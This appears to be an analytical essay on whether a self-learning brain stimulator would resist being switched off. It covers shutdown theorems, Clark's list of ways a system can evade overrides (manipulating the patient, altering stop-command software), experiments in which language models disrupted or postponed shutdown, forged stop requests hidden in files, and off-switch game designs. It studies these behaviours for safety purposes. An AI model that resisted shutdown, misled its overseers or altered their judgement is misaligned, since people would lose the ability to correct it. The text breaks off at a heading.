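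The result depends on several idealisations. It covers optimal policies, while real training produces policies that are merely good. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, but a stimulator gets only a few noisy signals. The result on shutdown also concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward and don't discount the future. Finally, "most" gives every shuffled reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't do this, because they usually try to write a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power.

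For a device with a known reward function, the count is mainly a warning about the default. How the off state scores under the actual formula matters more. If every step after a stop scores zero, the formula by Carter and colleagues makes the off state the best state, which puts that formula in the minority of 1 in 31.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks when an agent that ranks outcomes in a sensible way will interfere with its own shutdown button. This question is narrower and doesn't depend on counting goals. His first theorem, which needs six conditions, concerns a moment when the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These choices change the probability of a press and nothing else about the future.

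| Thornley's condition | What it means for the stimulator |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its ranking of two futures doesn't depend on which others are available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts at least one step ahead what would follow a press or no press |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Two histories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button rank equally |
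| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally ranked futures makes no difference |
| Transitivity | Its rankings don't run in circles |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher probability of the future it ranks higher |

Given these conditions, an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will reliably try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which it prefers.

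Whether the stimulator does better by discouraging or provoking a press of the button depends on whether continued operation earns or loses points, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the patient will press the button with probability 0.1 if the stimulator does nothing to influence the press, 0.02 if it discourages the press and 0.5 if it provokes one. If the rest of the day is worth 10 points without a press and nothing after one, these options are worth 9, 9.8 and 5 points, so discouraging the press is best. If every hour of operation instead carries a penalty, so that the rest of the day is worth −10 without a press, the values become −9, −9.8 and −5, and provoking the press is best.

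A stimulator that ranks futures by expected total reward automatically meets four of the six conditions. It also meets the condition on button manipulation unless someone adds a penalty for tampering. Backward Induction is the only demanding condition, because the device has to predict something about the button press. The setting fits a stimulator less well, because the device's choices rarely affect the button alone. Almost anything it does to make a press less likely also changes the brain signal, and with it the rest of the day's reward.

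The second theorem explains why it is hard to build an agent that doesn't care about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It could have a short life or a long one and discover zero to five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of outcomes and its rankings are consistent, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs. By the same reasoning, a stimulator that can tell good treatment from poor will often score better with one length of operation than another.

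The third theorem drops the assumption that an agent can influence the button without giving anything up. It shows that the more weight an agent gives to later reward, the more it will give up now to prevent or cause a press later. Thornley's fact-finder would forgo 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. The stimulator in the 24-hour example similarly picks the mild setting, giving up 0.2 points an hour for a lower chance of an override. The patient would want exactly that sacrifice. The theorem applies whether the device uses a gentler current or sends the clinician a misleading report, since either way it gives up something now to make a press less likely.

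Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of solving this problem by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. In training, designers can punish the kinds of interference they think of, but the agent may learn to avoid only those. Even if the device learned a general aversion to interfering, an unusually large reward might outweigh it.

### Override as a running cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats the human power to intervene as reducing what the system can expect to achieve. If the system would achieve X with no overrides and expects to lose d to them, it can expect X − d. In the 24-hour example, d is 14.8 points for the strong setting and 3.8 for the mild one. Because d grows as people become more willing to intervene, anything that makes them less willing raises the expected total, whatever the goal.

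Clark admits that this is close to true by definition under his conditions. The goal must require the system to keep operating, its success must not depend on people's welfare, and the system must give overrides no credit as corrections. If the stimulator's calculation included the chance that a clinician would fix a faulty sensor and so improve its later scores, an override could be worth having. The discount also shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which Clark concedes makes it "an incentive, not a prediction".

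The more original part of his paper classifies the ways a system can respond. It can comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who might intervene, or remove their ability to do so. A stimulator could comply by lowering the current. It would become indispensable if the patient came to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared switch it off. It could influence the patient through stimulation that made them less likely to press stop, or remove their ability to intervene by altering the software that receives the stop command. Each response gives up some reward, and a system that maximises its reward chooses the one that leaves it with the most.

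Clark then asks whether a better goal would help. A system whose goal really requires human welfare gains nothing from destroying the people it serves. It may still gain from managing the few who hold the override, because if only they are harmed, the loss to total welfare is tiny. Under his assumptions, that loss deters the system only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal the system would recover by managing them.

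Clark doesn't discuss how an implant changes this calculation. When the patient holds the off-switch and the goal is the patient's welfare, the overseer is the only person whose welfare counts, so a loss to them isn't diluted by anyone else's welfare. The device would then have a strong reason not to interfere with the patient's judgement, provided that the goal counts control over one's treatment as part of welfare. If the clinician or the maker holds the switch instead, misleading them doesn't directly count against the goal. If the device is scored only on a biomarker and its power use, the score doesn't include welfare at all, so misleading even the patient wouldn't directly lower it.

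*The Veto Variable* is a recent single-author paper whose figures come from assumed conditions, not measurements. It is more useful for listing what a device might gain from having no override than for showing that any device will pursue those gains.

### Which objections survive in a device with one goal?

Thorstad argues that this line of reasoning proves less than its supporters think. He disputes the claim that it would be hard to shut down an AI system about to cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Several of his objections depend on features that a stimulator doesn't have.

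He points out that an agent may have many goals. Self-preservation may help with one and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, so the argument needs to explain how the agent weighs its goals. This is a fair point about a general assistant trained on human conversation. But the reward function that Carter and colleagues wrote has only two terms, and neither could give a stimulator a reason to obey the patient. The objection would apply if designers added a term for the patient's wishes, and its strength would depend on that term's weight.

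Thorstad also observes that most goals would suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives an agent a reason to let people stop it. An implant whose harm is limited to one patient lacks that reason, because it could damage the patient's speech, sleep or mood and still lower its biomarker.

Thorstad answers Thornley with the example of his own dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once asked to drop it, it would rather do that. Thorstad says Thornley's first theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request gives the agent reason to think that carrying on may have very bad results, and it means that carrying on would defy what somebody wants. Either can make stopping the better choice, if the agent can understand the warning or cares about the wish. The stimulator's six input numbers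 describe brain activity and don't include requests, and even if they did, the score wouldn't take a request into account.

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramár. They assume that training settles how an agent behaves in the states it has visited, and that every goal consistent with that behaviour is equally likely to guide it elsewhere. They show that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad replies that modern systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never met one in training. This reply depends on broad training experience. A small controller trained only on brain signals has no related cases to generalise from when it receives a stop command, so the assumption is harder to dismiss for a stimulator than for a large model. This may not matter much,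 because a controller that small may have no means of affecting the stop command.

His complaint about the evidence fully applies here. The experiments on shutdown use language models, and much of the discussion rests on a few artificial tasks. The closest thing to a test with a stimulator is Gupta and colleagues' simulated bandit controller, which deleted a setting when the patient reported discomfort. Like a thermostat, that program could not prevent the correction, because it had no way to affect whether the patient complained.

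### What language models do when told to stop

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some of the thirteen language models they tested disrupted a shutdown to finish a list of maths problems. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour. When the prompt told the models to comply, the disruption rate fell to zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3. The rate for xAI's Grok 4 stayed at 72 per cent, but fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutting down took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Much of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about which instruction took priority.

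Newer models show a smaller version of the problem. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at different points in recorded sessions of software work. The models could check a digital signature to tell a real request from a forged one. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded from real developers. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, 11.7 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never went above 0.3 per cent.

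Some models said they doubted that the request was genuine, others that the task came first, and others that they had nearly finished. One model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a request was authentic but still asked to postpone the stop because it hadn't submitted its work. Many of the failures came with no explanation, and a stated reason doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the harder coding tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent, and Qwen's reached 47.5 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files that the models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. An implant that takes commands by radio must also distinguish real requests from false ones. If it obeys anyone who sends a stop command, a stranger can end the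 patient's treatment, but if its checks are too strict, it may reject commands from the patient's own doctor.

These tests measure what a model does after it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that talked its operator out of ever making one would get a perfect score. For a stimulator, measuring this kind of influence is more important than measuring the response to a request, because the device has little scope to argue with a stop command but acts all day on the person who decides whether to send one. The tested models were also pursuing tasks they had just been given, so the results don't show how a system would behave if training had left it with a goal of its own.

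### Avoidance without a plan

To plan resistance to being switched off, a device needs a model of the world that includes its off-switch, a prediction of how a press would affect its reward, and an action that it expects to make the press less likely. Thornley's condition of Backward Induction describes the minimum foresight this requires. A language model that reads about its own shutdown has most of these components, but none of the controllers that engineers have built for brain stimulation represents an off-switch.

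Trial and error can produce avoidance of overrides without any of this. Reinforcement learning makes actions more common when higher total reward follows them. If overrides reduce a day's total, the device learns to do less of what preceded them and more of what it did on uninterrupted days. It doesn't have to connect the lost reward with a button or a person.

Two stimulation patterns might lower the biomarker equally and each earn 1 point an hour. The first disturbs the patient's sleep and has a 10 per cent chance of drawing an override each hour. The second leaves the patient drowsy and has a 2 per cent chance. A device that only recorded the average daily total for each pattern would get about 9.2 points for the first and 19.2 for the second. Single days vary a lot, because an early override can wipe out most of a day's points. But after five days on each pattern, the second would have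 the higher average nearly every time, so in less than two weeks the device would learn to prefer the pattern that makes the patient less likely to object.

A device would learn to treat human intervention as an obstacle only under three conditions. It must count reward over a period long enough to include the override, the override must lower that total, and the device must be able to do something, by accident at first, that makes overrides less frequent. The one-second episodes that Carter and colleagues use don't meet the first condition. A stimulator that learned over whole days in a living patient could meet all three, although it would learn slowly if it received only one reward total a day and had thousands of possible patterns to try instead of two.

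Planned and learned avoidance call for different checks. If a device plans, an engineer may be able to find its predictions about the off-switch and work out why they are there. If it has learned avoidance from interrupted days, it may have no such predictions. The log would show a policy that changed a little each week, with every setting in the approved range, a steady or improving biomarker and fewer overrides. Successful treatment would leave the same record, so to tell the two apart, a clinician would need a measure of the patient's condition that doesn't feed the device's score, such as a test of alertness or a comparison with a few days on the old constant settings.

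## Can a person oversee a device that acts on their own brain?

If a patient leaves the stimulator running for months, the doctor will probably conclude that the treatment suits them. That conclusion is sound only if the patient is more likely to object to harmful stimulation than to good stimulation. A device that acts on mood, drive or judgement can make the patient less likely to object to harmful stimulation, even if the off-switch still works.

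### How much an objection tells the doctor

Suppose that in any week there is a 20 per cent chance that the stimulator has drifted into harmful settings. Even if it has not, there is a 10 per cent chance that the patient complains. The table uses these invented numbers to show how likely the doctor should think harmful settings are after a complaint, and after no complaint.

| Chance that the patient complains in a harmful week | Chance of harm after a complaint | Chance of harm after no complaint |
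|---|---|---|
| 80% (clear judgement) | 67% | 5% |
| 10% (same as in a good week) | 20% | 20% |
| 2% (harm suppresses complaints) | 5% | 21% |

In the middle row, the doctor learns nothing from whether the patient complains. The last row is worse. Nearly all the complaints come from weeks when the treatment is fine, so a doctor who acts on them will mostly undo good settings.

A patient can still be a useful overseer if stimulation somewhat affects their judgement. If it halved their chance of complaining in both good and harmful weeks, a complaint would still mean a 67 per cent chance of harm, but the chance of harm in a week without a complaint would rise from 5 to 14 per cent. The problem is more serious when the harmful settings also suppress complaints. This also affects some theoretical proposals for making a system accept shutdown, because they treat the person's decision as evidence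 of what is good for them.

### What stimulation can do to judgement

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes the best-known case, that of a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands with advanced Parkinson's disease. He had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that surgeons often target in this disease. Three years after the operation, he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He was chaotic and grandiose and had serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. His doctors could restore his insight by changing the stimulation, but his movement symptoms then became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

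He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage daily tasks. The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose the ward. The hospital admitted him under a legal committal, as he wished.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) retold the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* and added that the problem had developed gradually. As the disease progressed, the gap narrowed between the stimulation he needed to move and the amount that disinhibited him. Training a stimulator only to lower beta power would not have taught it to stay inside that gap or to raise an alarm when the gap closed.

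*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes another case, reported by Sensi and colleagues, in which a 64-year-old man became violent on the second day after surgery. He attacked medical staff and his family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and they eventually controlled it with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic drug.

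The location of the stimulation also matters. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* covers 22 Parkinson's patients whose mood rose during their first programming sessions after surgery. The researchers identified the electrode contact that set off the euphoria in each patient. One suggested explanation is that current from such a contact reaches a part of the subthalamic nucleus involved in emotion.

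Researchers selected these patients because the effect had occurred, so the cases can't show how common it is. The wider evidence is mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that most studies comparing patients before and after surgery find fewer impulse-control disorders afterwards. But doctors often reduce dopamine medication after the operation, which could explain some of the improvement. Tests that compare patients with the treatment switched on and off give less consistent results.

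*Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (Cyron, 2016) traces reports of mental side effects back to 1995 and notes that large series from experienced centres tend to find milder ones. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality as the most common problems and describes them as poorly understood. Individual cases of changed judgement are therefore well documented, but their frequency is much less certain. Those cases also arose under settings doctors had chosen. A stimulator that tried new settings at home, without a clinician present, might produce such effects more or less often.

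### Estrangement and control

Some patients notice the device's influence and dislike it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes one Parkinson's patient who said "I feel like a robot" and another who said "I feel like an electric doll", both from a 2006 study by Schüpbach and colleagues. Other researchers argue that users of brain devices see themselves as active operators and value the abilities they regain. Richter also cites Bluhm and colleagues, who criticize philosophers for concentrating on extreme changes and neglecting the more ordinary problems of adjusting to a device.

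A patient who feels like a robot may oversee the device better than one who feels wonderful and sees nothing to report. Estrangement is unpleasant, but the estranged patient is still comparing the device's effects with some idea of how they ought to feel.

Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive stimulation. Fifty-seven per cent raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control, and 30 per cent mentioned effects on personality and identity. These figures measure researchers' concerns, not how many patients feel controlled. Several researchers worried that patients might not notice an inappropriate change because the device makes it automatically.

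One researcher warned against giving patients too much control over any device that stimulates the brain's reward system, because of the "potential for self-abuse". The researcher thought it wise to let patients turn such a device on or off but not adjust it. This warning was about a possible risk, not a reported case. A handset that lets patients correct the device may also let them chase a pleasant effect. A handset that could stop or lower the stimulation, but never raise it above the doctor's setting, would remove much of that temptation while still letting patients override the device.

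### When the system can change what the person wants

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced it with a family of reward functions, because people's values can change and an AI system can influence the change. They write the reward for one step as

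R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is what the system does, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. The symbol θ stands for the person's values at the time of judging. The same step can get different scores under different θ, so the designer has to decide which scores count.

An invented example shows how much depends on that decision. The stimulator can use a gentle setting or a strong one that causes euphoria. At first, the patient rates a day on the gentle setting at 6 points and a day on the strong one at 2. After five days on the strong setting, the patient's values shift, and the patient rates a gentle day at 3 and a strong day at 9. The table gives the total for 30 days on each setting.

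| Whose ratings count | Gentle setting | Strong setting | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient as they were at the start | 180 | 60 | Gentle |
| The patient on each day | 180 | 235 | Strong |
| The patient on the last day, judging the whole month | 180 | 270 | Strong |

In the second row's design, which many people would think of first, an engineer adds the patient's daily rating to the reward function. But if the stimulator can change the ratings as well as the symptoms, changing the ratings may be the easier way to increase the reward. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques can systematically create incentives for this questionable influence.

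A more cautious designer could allow only a setting that both versions of the patient rank first, but no setting in the example qualifies. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment and found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. Their result suggests that a better formula alone won't remove the need to choose, though it doesn't mean that every kind of influence is equally bad.

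### Which self should count?

One reason to use the patient's values from before the implant is that the device can't have altered them, but an illness may already have done so. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that obsessive-compulsive disorder or anorexia can itself damage a person's identity, so a change after stimulation could be a benefit of treatment. They distinguish numerical identity, or whether someone is literally the same person, from narrative identity, which includes their values, roles and understanding of themselves. Stimulation changes narrative identity, as divorce or bereavement can. They judge the change by whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating.

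That question is hard to use as a safeguard because stimulation can affect the answer. The euphoric patient in the example might sincerely call the change liberating.

Another possibility is to ask what the patient would want on reflection. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of theory about this. In internalist theories, what matters is whether people endorse their desires when they examine them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him. In externalist theories, how the desire arose also matters, because someone can endorse a desire that another person planted.

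The externalist test suits the stimulator better. If stimulation changes both a desire and the patient's attitude to it, the patient will approve of the desire on reflection and the internalist test will not detect a problem. A doctor could at least check whether the desire appeared soon after a change of settings. But that timing isn't conclusive, since ordinary ambition returning after years of depression might also follow a change of settings.

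Philosophers have read the Dutch patient's choice both ways. As Richter recounts, Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulation on. Glannon saw a paradox about autonomy, because the man competently decided to give up his competence to make later decisions. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculation without testimony from the patient, who may simply have wanted to get out of bed.

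### Could control from outside help?

Pugh and colleagues call unauthorised control of someone's brain implant "brainjacking". They know of no such attack on a deep brain stimulator, but researchers have documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers. A hacker with detailed knowledge of a patient might use reinforcement learning to train that patient towards or away from certain behaviour. A stimulator that learned from overrides could train the patient in a similar way without a hacker.

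Pugh and colleagues argue that outside control of a person's device could sometimes increase parts of that person's autonomy. They use the philosopher Dan Brock's definition, in which autonomy includes the ability to form, revise and pursue a plan of life. Someone can have full control of their device and still be unable to pursue any plan.

One of their hypothetical patients, Betty, has severe anorexia and agrees to stimulation, which seems to improve her eating. She then becomes reluctant to continue because she regards anorexia as part of who she is. Her condition worsens, and her parents consider taking control of the device. If the illness is causing her refusal, and more stimulation would restore her ability to make judgements about her own life, her parents' intervention might leave her more autonomous.

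This is a serious argument against always treating the patient's current wish as final, but a much weaker one for letting someone else take over. The parents would have to know that the refusal came from the illness, that stimulation would correct her judgement rather than merely make her agree, and that they weren't just enforcing their own wishes. Betty's later gratitude wouldn't prove them right, because the stimulation might have produced it.

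### One agent or two?

Whether the device is separate from the patient also affects whether it can wrong them. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient, X, with a self-learning implant for depression. She agrees to a treatment that acts on her brain's serotonin system, much as her antidepressants did. After several months of learning, the implant begins to stimulate the dopamine reward circuit. This prevents a depressive episode but leaves her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

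X agreed to a device that adapts, but Tesink and colleagues doubt that her consent covered what it did. They compare the implant to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst, sees some spots nearby, and performs a second, non-urgent procedure without asking. Whether the implant has infringed X's rights depends partly on how many agents are involved.

| Relation | What it means | Can the device wrong X? |
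|---|---|---|
| Two agents | The device acts on X's brain, and X then acts on the resulting beliefs and wishes | Yes, much as another person could |
| One agent | The device is part of X's own agency, like other processes that feed into her thinking | No, because people usually hold rights only against others |
| Hybrid | Device and patient sometimes act separately and sometimes as one | Only when they act separately |

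X and the device might count as one agent because the device may cause so many of her mental states that nobody can separate its contribution from hers. Glannon has argued that sharing control with a device isn't fundamentally different from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a healthy brain. If so, the euphoria would wrong X no more than an involuntary memory would. A critic could answer that an action isn't properly hers if it was set off by the device's stimulation rather than by her own mental state.

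The hybrid view avoids both extremes but is hard to apply. People who act together usually know something of each other's intentions, but X can't see how the device reaches its decisions. It would also be hard to tell which of her actions were joint, so she might not know when she had grounds for complaint.

If the one-agent view guided patient protection, patients would also lose protection against the device just as its influence became greatest, because the view becomes more plausible as the device contributes more to their thoughts. Tesink and colleagues recognise that rights alone may protect patients too little, and they suggest that other safeguards may have to take over.

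### Is the device a moral agent at all?

All three answers in the table assume that the device can infringe a right. Lightning can trigger a seizure without violating anyone's rights. Tesink and colleagues adopt a minimal definition of moral agency, which requires only that a system act autonomously, interact with its surroundings and adapt. It need not be conscious or blameworthy. They acknowledge that this definition is contested and that stricter accounts require consciousness.

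According to Tesink and colleagues, Kellmeyer and colleagues went further in 2016 and argued that a brain device has moral agency if its learning makes it so complex that even its designers can't predict what it will do. In their view, such a device has both intelligence and autonomy. They also suggested that the human user's autonomy might have to extend to the algorithm.

Richter distinguishes three levels of autonomy and argues that devices can reach only the first two. Operational autonomy is choosing the means to a given end, and strategic autonomy is choosing among ends within a framework that someone else has set. Moral autonomy requires recognising a principle as a reason for one's own action, in a community whose members recognise each other as able to do so. Since devices can never be moral agents in his view, patients, clinicians, researchers and developers remain responsible.

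Richter's argument is stronger here, at least for a brain stimulator. A device's unpredictability shows that its designers have lost some control over it, but not that it understands a duty. The makers of X's implant may not have foreseen the euphoria, but they chose to release a learning system that could stimulate her reward circuit, and they can be held responsible for that choice.

Tesink and colleagues argue that if the device is a separate wrongdoer, a doctor who knowingly lets it continue may be complicit. If the device is not a separate agent, the doctor can't be complicit in its wrong but could still be negligent. In either case, X needs somebody to stop the stimulation, and that person can act before philosophers agree on what the device is.

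### Recovering an independent judgement

A patient could leave instructions before the device can affect them. The Dutch patient in effect did this each time he was off stimulation, by making a decision that would bind him while manic. Richter thinks advance instructions could help when a patient falls into a mania that doctors can't treat, but he objects to using them when only the patient's personality has changed. He thinks removing the implant from a competent person who wants to keep it would be too great an intrusion, even if that person had once asked for its removal.

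A person writing advance instructions also has to anticipate the problem. X could hardly have ruled out a stimulation pattern that the device had not yet learned. She might do better to describe effects instead of settings, for example by asking her doctor to restore the fallback mode if she starts spending far more than usual. Restoring old settings is far easier to reverse than removing an implant, so it partly answers Richter's objection.

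The stimulator doesn't act on the brain of a second overseer, such as a doctor or partner. Other people can also see debts, missed sleep and frightened relatives, and they know things that a brain signal doesn't show. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues worried that a device might mistake a happy weekend at a family wedding for hypomania and reduce the patient's mood, a mistake that a partner who was at the wedding wouldn't make.

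Other people often know too little about what the device is doing, or learn it too late, to oversee it well. Tesink and colleagues observe that doctors and patients may be able to switch a device off but not know that they should, because they can't see what it has decided or predict the effects. Requiring a doctor's approval for each new pattern would help, but the delay could do harm when the device has to prevent a seizure or an acute episode. Relatives may also have interests of their own, as Betty's case shows. If a doctor relies mainly on what the patient says, the doctor's opinion is less independent of the patient's than it appears.

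The doctors of the Dutch patient used a third method, asking for his judgement while the stimulation was off. This removed the device's immediate effect, but he had to decide while facing life in bed, and someone in that position may accept almost anything that promises relief. Richter notes that it is unclear whether patients should give consent with stimulation on or off. Pausing the stimulation also may not undo changes that built up over months, and for some patients it would be dangerous.

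Comparing a patient's answers across device states is more useful than trusting any single answer. If the patient wants the same thing on the learned settings, on the old constant settings and during a safe pause, the wish probably doesn't depend on the latest stimulation pattern. If the answer changes, the doctor has found a dependence that a single interview would have missed, but still doesn't know which answer to follow. An instruction the patient gave earlier could settle that, and a partner could decide when to ask for the comparison. None of these people or methods is fully independent, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, provided the partner isn't just repeating what the patient says.

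### Would merging with the AI solve the problem?

Some writers think people should stop trying to stay separate from machines. Kennedy (2014), who works on brain interfaces, argued in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”* that implants could keep people "one step ahead" of intelligent computers. He imagined brains with unlimited memory, calculation and communication, perhaps housed in robotic bodies, but admitted that nobody knew how a brain would cope with so much information.

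Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, expects people to hand over control to AI systems gradually as they use AI to improve AI. He recommends continued merger with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. He uses "merger" loosely, counting language models trained on human writing as an early stage. In his view, a future hybrid might represent one person or a group and need not resemble a human being.

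Fully merging a person and an AI system into one agent could solve only part of the control problem. They would no longer be rivals, which could remove one motive for the system to resist the person. But people would still need to notice when the system's goals have gone wrong and correct them, which requires somebody who can judge the system from outside. If the AI part can change what the human part wants, agreement between them is no longer evidence that things are going well. X was content while her implant was making her impulsive, and if she and the implant had been one agent, there would have been nobody within it to object.

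Other people could still try to correct the merged system, but they would be interfering with a person, who may have a legal right to refuse, rather than adjusting a device. Kennedy himself feared that governments might use enhanced hybrids to dominate everyone else, and merger would not prevent that. Estep wants to keep meaningful human oversight while AI improves itself, which requires people whose judgement the AI has not already altered.

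## Can a system be designed to accept being switched off?

Researchers have proposed several designs for systems that would accept being stopped. One makes the system uncertain about what people want, so that being stopped gives it useful information. Others change how the system scores being stopped, prevent it from learning from the interruption, or make stopping its goal. Each design works only under certain conditions, and a device that acts on its overseer's brain does not meet some of them.

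### Treating a stop as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but it doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting her, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the off-switch.

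For the stimulator, the planned action could be a new evening setting. Say the change is worth +2 to the patient with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, and rejecting it is worth zero. If the stimulator makes the change without asking, the expected value is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5

A patient who judges perfectly would approve the change if it was good and reject it if it was harmful, so asking her is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off:

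Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the utility of the action, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action with that utility, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of the better alternative, either acting without asking or switching off. In the example, Δ is 0.9, the expected harm that the patient's veto prevents.

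Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because free, accurate information can't make a decision worse on average. Even a robot that is 99% sure the new setting is good gains a little by asking, which is worth 1.98, compared with 1.95 for acting alone.

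This only works if the robot can learn something about its goal from the human's decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as before, because nothing it observes will give it more information about the reward. Random stops wouldn't give it any either. The controller that Carter and colleagues built has a fixed formula for its reward, so it cannot treat a press of the off-switch as evidence that the formula is wrong.

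### When the patient's judgement is poor

If the patient refuses good changes with probability s and approves harmful ones with probability q, asking is worth

1.4(1 − s) − 0.9q

| Patient | s | q | Value of asking | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Makes some mistakes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approves nearly everything, but refuses some good changes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
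| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

If a patient approves everything, the switch is useless, since the device does exactly what it would have done without her. In the last two rows, a device that maximised the patient's utility would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off-switch would be irresponsible. They also prove that when a robot is certain of what the human wants, deferring to her is the best choice only if she is perfectly rational.

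Their model of human error assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. In the stimulator example, asking stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 5.4. The patient then approves 59 per cent of good changes and 36 per cent of harmful ones. This is a reasonable model of a distracted patient. It is a poor model of someone whose judgement the stimulation has altered, because the most harmful settings may be the ones that raise q most.

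If the stimulator's model of the patient included this effect, the device would have a reason to avoid settings that make the patient less able to object, because each rise of 0.1 in q lowers the value of asking by 0.09. But the same calculation could lead it to bypass a patient whose judgement was already poor.

If the model left the effect out, the device would rely too heavily on her approval. With q at 1 and s at 0, her approval leaves the chance of harm at 30 per cent, but a device that assumed perfect judgement would calculate it as zero. Asking a clinician, whose brain the device doesn't stimulate, would avoid this particular error.

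A rational overseer may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI system that each observe only part of the situation. The system can always defer to a human who is fully informed and perfectly rational, but partial information can give it new reasons to disable the switch. The stimulator and its patient are in that position, because the device records a brain signal she can't see, and she knows about a bad cold or a family quarrel that the device can't detect.

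*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is of little use. A stimulator that adjusts its current many times a minute can't ask about every adjustment, though it could ask before using a new range or a new daily pattern. Too little uncertainty is worse, because a robot without any will disable its switch when the human is not fully rational, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows. The paper warns against building such systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

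*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. There, a system's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned, not from built-in uncertainty about the human's goals. This could suit a stimulator that faces the same choice every evening, but someone would still have to choose rewards that make asking worthwhile when the system should ask.

All these models are less useful for a device that measures only beta power. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the off-switch game assumes a system that already tries to maximise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

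### Compensating the system for a stop

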